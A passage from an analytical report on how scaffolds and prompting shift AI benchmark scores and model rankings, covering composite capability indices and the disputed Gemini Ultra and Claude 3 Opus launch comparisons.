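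These studies do not settle whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Among Yao and colleagues' ten models, those with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds. But Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 are strong models whose scores vary widely across scaffolds. A developer therefore can't rule out that a poor set-up will lower a strong model's launch score.

### How likely a large hidden gain is

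The table uses the full scores from two of these studies to count how often a model's score in one scaffold was far below its best score on the same benchmark. The counts give a rough estimate of how often a developer or outside tester would have published such a low score if they had reported each model's result in just one of the scaffolds.

| Study | Combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark | At least 10 points below the model's best | At least 20 points below |
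|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (general tasks) | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 66 | 16 | 2 |

A shortfall of 20 points appears in 4 of 136 combinations, or about 3%. Two are Qwen3.8-27B in the scaffolds Goose and Nanobot, and two are Claude Opus 5 on the hard command-line tasks. Shortfalls of 10 points are much more common in Li and colleagues' study, at about one in four. Both counts somewhat overstate how common real differences are, because each combination ran once and the best of several scores is partly luck.

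Developers usually launch a model with results from a scaffold they know well. Nine of the 136 combinations pair a model with its own developer's scaffold, and the furthest any of these fell below the best was 8 points, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Nine cases from two companies are too few for a firm estimate. Even if one launch in five hid a gain of 10 points or more, a sample of nine independent launches would include no such launch about 13% of the time. But the results suggest that a large hidden gain is more likely when an outside tester uses an unfamiliar scaffold, as happened on CORE-Bench, than when the developer uses its own.

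A gain on one set of tasks may also disappear on another. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then used the remaining tasks to compare those choices with one scaffold shared by all models. Average scores differed by no more than 0.14 points, though the share of tasks completed in full was about 2.6 points higher with the per-model choices.

All these counts cover scaffolds that already existed, but a released model may improve later because someone writes a new one. Automated searches for better scaffolds give some idea of how much a new one can add. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a gain of 9 points on one agent benchmark, from 53% to 62%, and a gain of 10 points on another, from 40%. A second, independent search on the first benchmark reached only 58.6%. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 72% to 81% on command-line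 tasks and from 60% to 77% on financial ones.

Other searches for better scaffolds found little or no improvement. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes ten attempts to improve a scaffold in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solved 70.8% of 89 command-line tasks. The best new version matched that score and the other nine did worse. The paper attributes this to stronger models needing less scaffolding, but GPT-5.3-Codex gained 8 points from a similar starting score, so a high first score does not rule out further gains. *Meta-Harness* reports 37.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 89 command-line tasks, only 2.1 points, or about two tasks, above the best scaffold that people had already built for it. The search had also used the same 89 tasks to choose its winner.

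## Whether later gains change the order of models

A new scaffold that adds 9 points to one model's score may add 9 points to competing models' scores too. The model then scores higher than it did at launch, but its rank stays the same.

### Lead under matched elicitation

A model's lead, at a given elicitation effort, is its score minus the best rival's score at the same effort:

lead of A at effort *e* = *S*_A(*e*) − max *S*_R(*e*)

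R is any rival available when A came out. *S*(*e*) is the score a model gets when testers spend effort *e* on it, using the set-up that suits it best. Effort includes the testers' working time and the attempts and computing they allow. A later gain shows that A was ahead only if A scores higher than R under matched elicitation.

With a single rival B, model A's later lead equals its lead at launch, plus A's later gain, minus B's. If A was released at parity, its launch lead was about zero, so its later lead is roughly the difference between the two gains. Even a large gain for A doesn't show that A is ahead unless B's gain has also been measured.

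Suppose A and B both launch at 60% on some benchmark, and an engineer then writes a new scaffold.

| What testers find later | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold helps both models equally | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| The scaffold helps A much more | 75% | 62% | +13 in this scaffold |
| Nobody tests B | 75% | unknown | unknown, at most +15 |
| B also gets its own best scaffold | 75% | 80% | −5 |

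If both models reach 75%, A was level with B on release day and still is. The launch tests underestimated the frontier at 60% but correctly showed the two models as level.

If B reaches only 62%, A is the better choice for anyone who uses this scaffold. A may be more capable, or the engineer may have designed the scaffold to suit A. To show that A was ahead overall, someone would have to put the same work into a scaffold for B and fail to close the gap.

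If nobody retests B, A's lead is 15 points minus whatever B would have gained. Testers can always put B back in its launch set-up, so its best score is at least 60% and A's lead is at most 15 points. There is no such limit on how far B could be ahead, because it might have reached 90%. Claude Opus 4.5's rise on CORE-Bench is an example, since other companies' models were not retested.

If B reaches 80% in a scaffold of its own, the evidence so far suggests B was 5 points ahead. Someone who had tested both models only in the shared scaffold would have wrongly put A ahead, by 13 points. If the engineers had spent a month on B's scaffold and only an afternoon on A's, more work on A's could change the order again. Anyone who claims that one model is ahead should therefore state how much work went into each model's scaffold.

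If there is more than one rival, all of them need to be tested, not just the runner-up. A third model, C, might launch at 57% and later reach 78%, which would put it ahead of A's 75% even if B stayed at 62%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, even A's 13-point lead over B is barely statistically significant, because the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points.

### How often rivals share a gain

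In the cases described earlier, how much other models gained from the same method varied widely. On GSM8K, PaLM gained about 90% as many points from step-by-step prompting as code-davinci-002 did. The olympiad pipeline helped Grok-4 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On CORE-Bench, three other Claude models gained about 7 points on average from the scaffold that raised Opus 4.5's score by 36. These striking cases are too few to give a typical rate.

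Three studies from 2026 offer broader evidence but appear to disagree. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings remain stable across scaffolds even when absolute scores become hard to predict. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the scaffold substantially reorders the models on most benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) also reports a change in order, though in a very small sample.

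| Study | Data | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndzomga | 8 benchmarks, 33 scaffolds | Rankings on some of a benchmark's tasks and on all of them | About 90% of pairs in the right order, even for agents in an unfamiliar scaffold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Princeton's leaderboard: 18 models, usually 2 scaffolds per benchmark | The same models in different scaffolds | Order mostly kept on SciCode, kept for 58% of pairs on GAIA, partly reversed on CORE-Bench |
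| Zhang and colleagues | One benchmark, 3 models, 4 scaffolds, 15 tasks each | The same models in different scaffolds | Order changed, but no difference was significant |

Ndzomga's study and the one by Gundlach and colleagues asked different questions. Differences in their data can't explain much of their disagreement, because seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks come from Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which also supplied all of Gundlach and colleagues' results.

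Running an agent on a full benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, so Ndzomga looked for a smaller set of tasks that would give the same ranking. The most reliable rule was to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. In one check, Ndzomga left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, chose the tasks from the remaining agents' results, and used those tasks to predict how the omitted agents would do on the full benchmark. The predicted order was right for about 90% of pairs of agents. Predictions of the actual scores were worse, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time.

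An "agent" in this study is a model and a scaffold together, so the rankings don't show whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Suppose model A scores 70% in one scaffold and 55% in another, while model B scores 60% and 65%. A smaller set of tasks that ranks these four results correctly gets a perfect score in Ndzomga's check, even though A leads in the first scaffold and B leads in the second. The smaller set is also part of the full benchmark, which makes the two rankings more likely to agree. On GAIA, it contains about half of all the tasks, and random sets of similar size did almost as well.

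Ndzomga argues that rankings are more trustworthy than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order unchanged. This holds if a scaffold shifts every model's score in the same way, but whether scaffolds do this is the question to settle for a model released at parity.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the same models on different scaffolds and found both patterns about equally often. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own work made every model more accurate and cheaper to run than the general-purpose scaffold did. On GAIA, a scaffold designed for web research helped some models and hurt others.

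Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of model pairs that keep their order is (τ + 1)/2. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

Some of this reordering could be chance, since HAL generally runs each combination only once. Liu and Han found that repeating an unchanged coding test altered the outcome on 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, a score on GAIA's 165 tasks would vary by about 2 points from run to run. Two models whose true scores are 3 points apart would then keep their order in only about three out of four comparisons, even if the scaffold had no effect. For chance alone to lower that share to 58%, a typical pair would have to be only about 1.5 points apart. The models on the GAIA list range from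 DeepSeek V3 to OpenAI's o3, so the gaps are probably wider than that, and chance probably doesn't explain all of the reordering.

The negative correlation on CORE-Bench is weaker evidence because it comes from only the four Claude models that HAL ran in both CORE-Agent and Claude Code. When the models are ranked by their best run in each, four of the six pairs change order. Shuffling four models at random would reverse at least four pairs 37.5% of the time.

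The paper also describes its results inconsistently. The main text reports substantial reordering on most benchmarks, but the appendix, which gives the correlations and is the safer guide, describes most rankings as moderately well preserved. GAIA and CORE-Bench are the clear exceptions and shouldn't be taken as representative of agent benchmarks in general.

Gundlach and colleagues' other main result, that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, is not evidence about the order of models. They first predicted performance from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. But more capable models often cost more to run, so including the cost may already have accounted for some of the difference between models.

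Even without that problem, the result wouldn't show that scaffolds change which model is best. When the invented scaffold lifts both A and B from 60% to 75%, it accounts for all the variation in their scores and leaves them tied. Whether the order changes depends on how much more one model gains than another, which is the interaction between model and scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison has the right design but too little data. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in each of its four scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. The largest change in a single model's score was 26.7 points, which is only four of the 15 tasks run for each combination of model and scaffold. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation in outcomes and the model 0.8%, while nearly all the rest came from differences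 between tasks and from noise. Zhang and colleagues present these figures only as estimates.

The same paper has clearer evidence that a scaffold can hide differences between models. On ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records. The original scaffold did nearly all of this, and on one task seven models submitted identical files. When Zhang and colleagues gave these jobs to the models, four still scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. Extra help can therefore hide a lead as well as reveal one. The original marking also hid differences, because it checked only the form of the answer and gave invented records as much credit as correct ones. The "double" confound in the paper's title refers to the scaffold and the marking.

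The studies suggest that models with very different scores usually keep their order when the scaffold changes, while models with similar scores often don't. A model released at parity has a score similar to its rivals' by definition, so it is not surprising if a later test puts it ahead. But a change of order doesn't show how large the lead is, since a one-point change can be enough to reverse the order of two models. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard of maximum capability use each model's best result from several scaffolds. This is close to matched elicitation, provided each model gets the same number of tries.

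### What a composite index does with a re-test

Because the order can depend on the benchmark as well as the scaffold, many comparisons use a composite index, a single rating fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

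1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

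Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using only benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a rating of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

A later, higher score can raise a model's rating, but only if it is included in the data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with ratings for 264 models. Results come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and, mostly on older benchmarks, developers. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest.

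CORE-Bench is not on the list, so Opus 4.5's improvement there did not directly affect its rating. ARC-AGI-3 is not on the list either, so the rise OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is also excluded. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is included, and its public leaderboard had results from 23 scaffolds when Ndzomga collected the data, so a better scaffold could raise a model's rating. On benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, such as SWE-bench Verified, a new scaffold affects ratings only if Epoch AI adopts it.

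Keeping the highest score brings the index closer to each model's best performance, but it favours models that outsiders have tried in more scaffolds.

Epoch AI's own tests treat models more evenly, though they can give lower scores than developers report. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Anthropic reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings, which testers often don't publish in enough detail to trace the cause.

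The index can separate a shared gain from a lead only if the rivals are re-tested too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update fits all the models and benchmarks together again. If a new scaffold raises every model's score on a benchmark, the fit can treat the benchmark as easier and leave the ratings about where they were. If only A is re-tested, the fit tends to raise A's rating, even if the scaffold would have helped its rivals just as much.

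### How much one large gain moves a rating

The effect of a single re-test is easiest to calculate in logits. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and under the ECI formula it equals *α*(*C* − *D*), so it rises linearly with capability. An increase in score from 42% to 78% raises the logit from −0.32 to 1.27, or by about 1.6.

Dividing this rise by the slope gives the increase in capability implied by that benchmark alone. This is about 20 points with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and about 8 with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. But the rating combines evidence from all the model's benchmarks. If they all have the same slope and count equally, the rating increase is roughly the single-benchmark figure divided by the number of benchmarks. The table also converts points into time at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the highest rating has risen since September 2024.

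| Benchmarks in the model's rating | Increase if all slopes are 0.08 | Increase if all slopes are 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for illustration only) | 19.9 points (17 months) | 7.6 points (6 months) |
| 4 | 5.0 points (129 days) | 1.9 points (49 days) |
| 10 | 2.0 points (52 days) | 0.8 points (20 days) |
| 20 | 1.0 point (26 days) | 0.4 points (10 days) |

The real calculation gives more weight to benchmarks with steep slopes and less to those on which the model scores near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it rates a model. These details change the exact figures, but a very large gain on one benchmark out of 20 would still usually move the rating by only about a point.

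This dilution makes the index resistant to a single misleading launch score. Opus 4.5 at first looked no better than Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench. In the index, using data from September 2026, Opus 4.5 is rated 150.0 and Opus 4.1 is rated 144.4, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

In the same data, Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days before Opus 4.5, scores 153.1. A gain as large as the one from the CORE-Bench re-test, on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks with a slope of 0.08, would raise Opus 4.5's overall score by 2 points and leave it about a point behind. The same gain on one of only four benchmarks would put Opus 4.5 ahead, assuming Gemini gained nothing from a comparable re-test.

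Dilution can also hide a real lead in one field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with a rating of 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Someone worried about automated programming who looked only at the overall rating would have missed that lead.

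If a scaffold adds 1.6 logits to all of a model's benchmark results, the gain isn't diluted, however many benchmarks there are. The number of benchmarks that improved can therefore matter more than the size of the biggest jump in judging whether a later improvement changed a model's general standing.

### Converting a lead into time

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the trend of 14 points a year, one point is about 26 days of progress, so five points is about 130 days. Epoch AI also noted that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

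The conversion shows how long the frontier has typically taken to rise by that much, not how long a rival will take to catch up. Fable 5.2's lead was equal to more than four months of progress on the trend, but it lasted little more than a week. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also describes them as the two models at the top of the index.

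The rate also depends on the period. Epoch AI fitted it to 13 models that each set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Models without reasoning training had advanced at 6 points a year, so a one-point lead in 2023 equaled about two months of progress. Extending the newer trend to 12 November 2026 gives a rating of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2's rating was near the top of that range.

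A lead of one or two points is usually too small to show which model was ahead. In the September data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had ratings between 161.1 and 162.5, with 90% intervals about 6 points wide. These intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which define the scale. They don't directly give the uncertainty in the gap between two other models, which could be smaller if the errors in their ratings tend to go in the same direction. Even so, four models within 1.4 points of each other are better described as at parity than ranked.

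Ratings can move by similar amounts after release. GPT-6 Astra's rating rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in the November newsletter. New benchmark results may have raised it, or the refit may have shifted many models' ratings together. Three points is about 11 weeks on the trend, so comparing one model's new rating with another's old one could show a false lead. A fair comparison uses ratings from the same version of the index.

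### Why published research often can't settle the order

Most academic papers test older or weaker models, so they are a poor source of matched tests of a new model and its rivals. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, they compared the ECI ratings of the models tested with the rating of the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

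The 10.45-point figure reflects researchers' choice of models. Gringras and Salahshoor call it a "publication elicitation gap", which is easy to confuse with the elicitation gap of a single model. If a paper tests GPT-4o mini when a much stronger model is available, the difference between their ratings contributes to the figure. The figure does not measure how much better GPT-4o mini would have done with a different prompt or scaffold, and it does not mean that launch scores understate new models by 10 points.

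The size of the gap is also uncertain because few researchers report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that included a date and covered a model with an ECI rating, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. If the estimated dates are often too late, the main figure compares some papers with models that didn't yet exist when the researchers did their work. Researchers who report dates may also be more likely to use recent models.

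By either figure, the typical paper doesn't test the strongest model of its day, let alone that model and its closest rivals. Many also omit details that a later tester would need to match their conditions. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

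## Two disputed launches: Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus

Developers also have to decide which version of a rival model, and which of its scores, to compare their own model with. The rival may have an old score from its launch, a newer version with no official score, and a higher score that someone obtained with elaborate prompting. Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 both compared the new model mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4. In both cases, the new model's lead shrank or disappeared when people used a different score for GPT-4.

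### Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose level the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. Google's website showed this score beside 86.4% for GPT-4 and noted that earlier models had been tested with different prompting techniques.

OpenAI and Google used very different techniques. OpenAI had obtained 86.4% by showing GPT-4 five sample questions with answers before each test question. For Gemini Ultra, Google used a new method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model answers each question 32 times, reasoning step by step. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the testers use the answer the model gives without reasoning.

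Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives results for both models under several methods.

| How the testers asked | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions (OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4) | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Direct answer, both tested by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | −2.3 |
| 32 reasoned answers, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

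Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 only with the method Google designed. That method raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6 points over a direct answer and GPT-4's by 3, but repeated reasoning alone gave GPT-4 its whole gain. Gemini Ultra's reasoned and direct answers were apparently wrong on different questions, and the amount of agreement among the reasoned answers indicated which to trust. This is a real property of the model, and Google set the agreement threshold separately for each model. If each model uses the method that gives it the highest score, Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 points, less than the 3.6 points on Google's website.

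### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, replied six days after Google's announcement with work that had taken a couple of days. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) reports that GPT-4 reached 90.10% on MMLU with a prompting method called Medprompt+, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%.

Medprompt+ extends Medprompt, which *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes and tests on medical exam questions. Medprompt has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for a set of practice questions and discards every example that ends in a wrong answer. For each test question, it finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning. It then runs the test question five times, shuffling the answer options each time because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in a list, and chooses the most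 common answer.

On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 81.4% with five ordinary examples to 90.2%. Written-out reasoning contributed the most, about 3.4 points. Using GPT-4's own reasoning in the examples produced a score 3.1 points higher than using reasoning written by clinical experts, possibly because it suited the model's strengths and weaknesses. Medprompt also worked in other subjects, including law and electrical engineering, where it scored about 7 points higher than asking the question alone, a gain similar to that in medicine.

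With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on the full MMLU using five attempts per question and 89.56% using 20. To get past 90%, Microsoft added simpler prompts and used GPT-4's confidence in its answers to choose between the results, an approach it describes as related to Google's. Outside users could not yet reproduce this because OpenAI's service did not show the confidence figures.

The final gap of 0.06 points is about ten questions out of 16,000, far less than chance variation, so the two results are a tie. The comparison was also unmatched, because Microsoft set its result with GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, beside Google's published score without trying Medprompt on Gemini Ultra. Medprompt might have improved Gemini Ultra's score too, but *From Medprompt to o1* reports that worked examples, one part of the method, made OpenAI's o1 perform worse.

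Microsoft's reply showed that Google had not established a lead over GPT-4's best performance. Microsoft also published GPT-4 scores, mostly obtained with simple prompts, on six other benchmarks that Google had used. GPT-4 was ahead on all six, by 15 points in mathematics. Gemini Ultra was not yet on general sale in December 2023, so it could not have moved the frontier of available models then, whatever its score.

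### The reported promise

Three months later, the same Microsoft scores for GPT-4 became evidence in a dispute about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, had talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and come away believing that the company had a commitment to "not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's message about this has since been taken down, so readers now rely on other people's quotations of it.

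Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that left the same impression. Gwern understood the policy to be that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. A later critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, understood it the same way. Several other people recalled similar remarks from Anthropic employees.

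Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, recalled talking regularly with senior staff before he joined in 2023 and never hearing such a promise. He understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and attributed the rumour to honest miscommunication. Other employees reportedly said that staying behind the frontier had been an informal priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

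People who searched for a written public promise did not find one. The nearest public statements describe caution without ruling anything out. *Core views on AI safety*, for example, describes holding back the first Claude. Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern replied that this was compatible with the reported policy, because a company can train the best model without releasing it.

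Moskovitz and Gwern each gave a first-hand account of talking to Amodei, and the accounts agree closely, so he probably did say something that a careful listener could take as a policy on releases. Hubinger's account does not contradict this, since he was not describing those conversations. But nobody has produced Amodei's exact words, and the version attributed to Moskovitz depends on the word "meaningfully", which Moskovitz did not define.

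### Claude 3 Opus at launch

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Its announcement showed Opus ahead of GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. As Chan points out, none of the GPT-4 scores was for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had already released. Chan says the scores were for the original version from March 2023, which is slightly inaccurate. The score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, was for a version from June 2023, and the score on MATH, a mathematics test, matches a figure that Google measured that November.

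The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude 3 lags behind GPT-4 Turbo* explains that OpenAI had not published benchmark results for GPT-4 Turbo, so Anthropic had no official figures to use. A footnote in Anthropic's announcement did say that engineers had optimised prompts and examples and reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model. These were Microsoft's results, and Chan put them in a table beside Anthropic's on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on every benchmark that had results for both models.

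The table below gives six of the tests, with two later findings for GPT-4 Turbo added.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Older GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Opus's lead over older GPT-4 | Opus's lead over GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.8% | 86.4% | 86.5% (April 2024 version) | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 95.0% | 92.0% | 95.3% | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.1% | 52.9% | 68.4% | +7.2 | −8.3 |
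| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% | 87.8% | +17.9 | −2.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 86.8% | 83.1% | 89.0% | +3.7 | −2.2 |
| GPQA | about 50% | 35.7% | no score at launch | about +15 | slightly ahead, according to Chan |

The MMLU figure for GPT-4 Turbo comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which cites OpenAI's own test suite. The figure is for a version released after Opus.

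Even careful readers could confuse the versions of GPT-4. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* says Anthropic's benchmarks show Opus "edging out" GPT-4 Turbo, but the MMLU score it quotes, 86.4%, is the one OpenAI reported for the original GPT-4.

### A newer model, not better prompts

Anthropic suggested in a footnote that better prompts might explain the higher GPT-4 results. If so, the original comparison would have understated what GPT-4 could do. But when Chan read Microsoft's code, he found no elaborate prompting behind these scores. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4. Microsoft's own list of methods also shows that it used no worked examples for GSM8K, MATH or HumanEval. The 15-point rise on MATH therefore came mainly from a change of model, and is little evidence of hidden ability in the original GPT-4.

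On MMLU, Microsoft did use Medprompt+. The original GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.5% with one step-by-step answer per question and 90.1% with Medprompt+, so nearly all of the improvement over the original seems to have come from prompting. One set of published results for "GPT-4" therefore mixed the effects of a new model and a new prompting method.

### Did the release advance the frontier?

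People drew three conclusions from the launch. The first, held by some, was that Claude 3 Opus had advanced the frontier. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called its scores "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since GPT-4's release. The GPQA result also supported this view, as did some people who used the model. Chan showed that the benchmark comparison was misleading but still thought Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 version of the time, particularly for help with coding and creative writing.

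Others thought Opus had only matched the frontier. GPT-4 Turbo was ahead on most of the shared benchmarks, and it scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3 when Lech Mazur gave both models the same prompts for 267 word puzzles. In late March, Opus took first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Jeffrey, in *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*, reports that the ratings were 1253 to 1251 and that the margin of error left Opus tied with two versions of GPT-4. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the votes. Willison, in *The king is dead*, welcomed the result as the first time the best available models came from a company other than OpenAI, but said it had taken a year for anyone to "catch up".

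A third group thought that the promise mattered more than the scores. One critic argued that if Opus was not ahead of its rivals, Anthropic's announcement was misleading, and if it was ahead, the company had misled those who believed it would stay behind. But Opus could have had a small lead, which would make the announcement roughly true without "meaningfully" advancing the frontier. The critics' better point is that advertising a lead can speed up a race even if the real lead is tiny. Some users did say they would move from GPT-4 to Claude. Defenders of the release replied that a second strong company would split the available investment and reduce the profits any one developer could expect.

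These positions are partly compatible. Opus could have been slightly better for some kinds of work and on par overall, and Anthropic could still have owed its early supporters an explanation of what it had meant.

### Three ways to score GPT-4

The benchmark evidence gives a different verdict depending on which GPT-4 score a judge uses.

| Score used for GPT-4 | Result for Claude 3 Opus | Verdict on the release |
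|---|---|---|
| Older versions, as in Anthropic's announcement | ahead on all six tests, by 0.4 to 17.9 points | advanced the frontier |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without elaborate prompting | behind on four tests, slightly ahead on two | roughly matched it |
| Best known score (MMLU only, with Medprompt+) | behind by 3.3 points | fell short of it |

If the frontier means the best model available on the release date, the middle row is the right comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale when Opus came out. It was also cheaper, at $30 per million output tokens against $75 for Opus. The older scores show only that Opus had overtaken a model from the year before. On this evidence, Anthropic released Opus at about parity. Opus may have led in graduate-level science and practical coding, but the benchmarks did not settle this.

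The bottom row is unfair to Opus because nobody tested it with Medprompt+, which raised GPT-4's MMLU score 3.7 points above OpenAI's original figure. If Opus had gained as much, it would have scored 90.5% and kept its 0.4-point lead over GPT-4.

The evidence does not show that Opus was stronger than its launch scores, although the dispute is sometimes taken as such a case. GPT-4's scores changed while Opus's stayed as Anthropic had reported them, and Opus's apparent lead shrank. The nearest thing to evidence of hidden ability is that users such as Chan found Opus better at coding than its scores suggested. But short programming tests may be a poor guide to everyday coding, and the models were level in the Chatbot Arena votes, which reflect ordinary use.

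## What a developer can know at launch

GPT-4 Turbo was on sale when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, so anyone could have tested the two models in the same way, but only in scaffolds that already existed. A developer that wants to release at parity has to estimate, using only the tests it can run before launch, how far its model's scores and its rivals' scores will rise afterward.

### Why test results are lower bounds

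Solving a problem in a fair test shows that a model can solve it, at least in that set-up. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped too soon. A developer's best test result is therefore a lower bound on what people could get from the model, however many tests the developer runs.

If a model fails a test *n* times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3/*n*, because a higher chance would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. This limit applies only to the set-up used in the test. Qwen3-8B failed Kim and colleagues' question about the film *Blow Out* in all 128 attempts with the original scaffold, so its chance of success with that scaffold was probably below 2.3%, but it succeeded in 95% of attempts with the improved scaffold.

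Testers can get closer to a general upper bound by giving themselves advantages that most users lack. They can use a version of the model that has not learned to refuse requests, fine-tune it on similar tasks, or give it far more computing power. If the model still fails, users without these advantages will probably fail too. But the testers are a small group with a deadline, and a popular model may have millions of users after release, one of whom may think of something the testers missed.

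Comparing two models is harder still, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't bound the difference. If A and B can each score at least 60%, the true gap between them could be anything from 40 points in A's favour to 40 points in B's.

### What people could get from a model, and how it will behave

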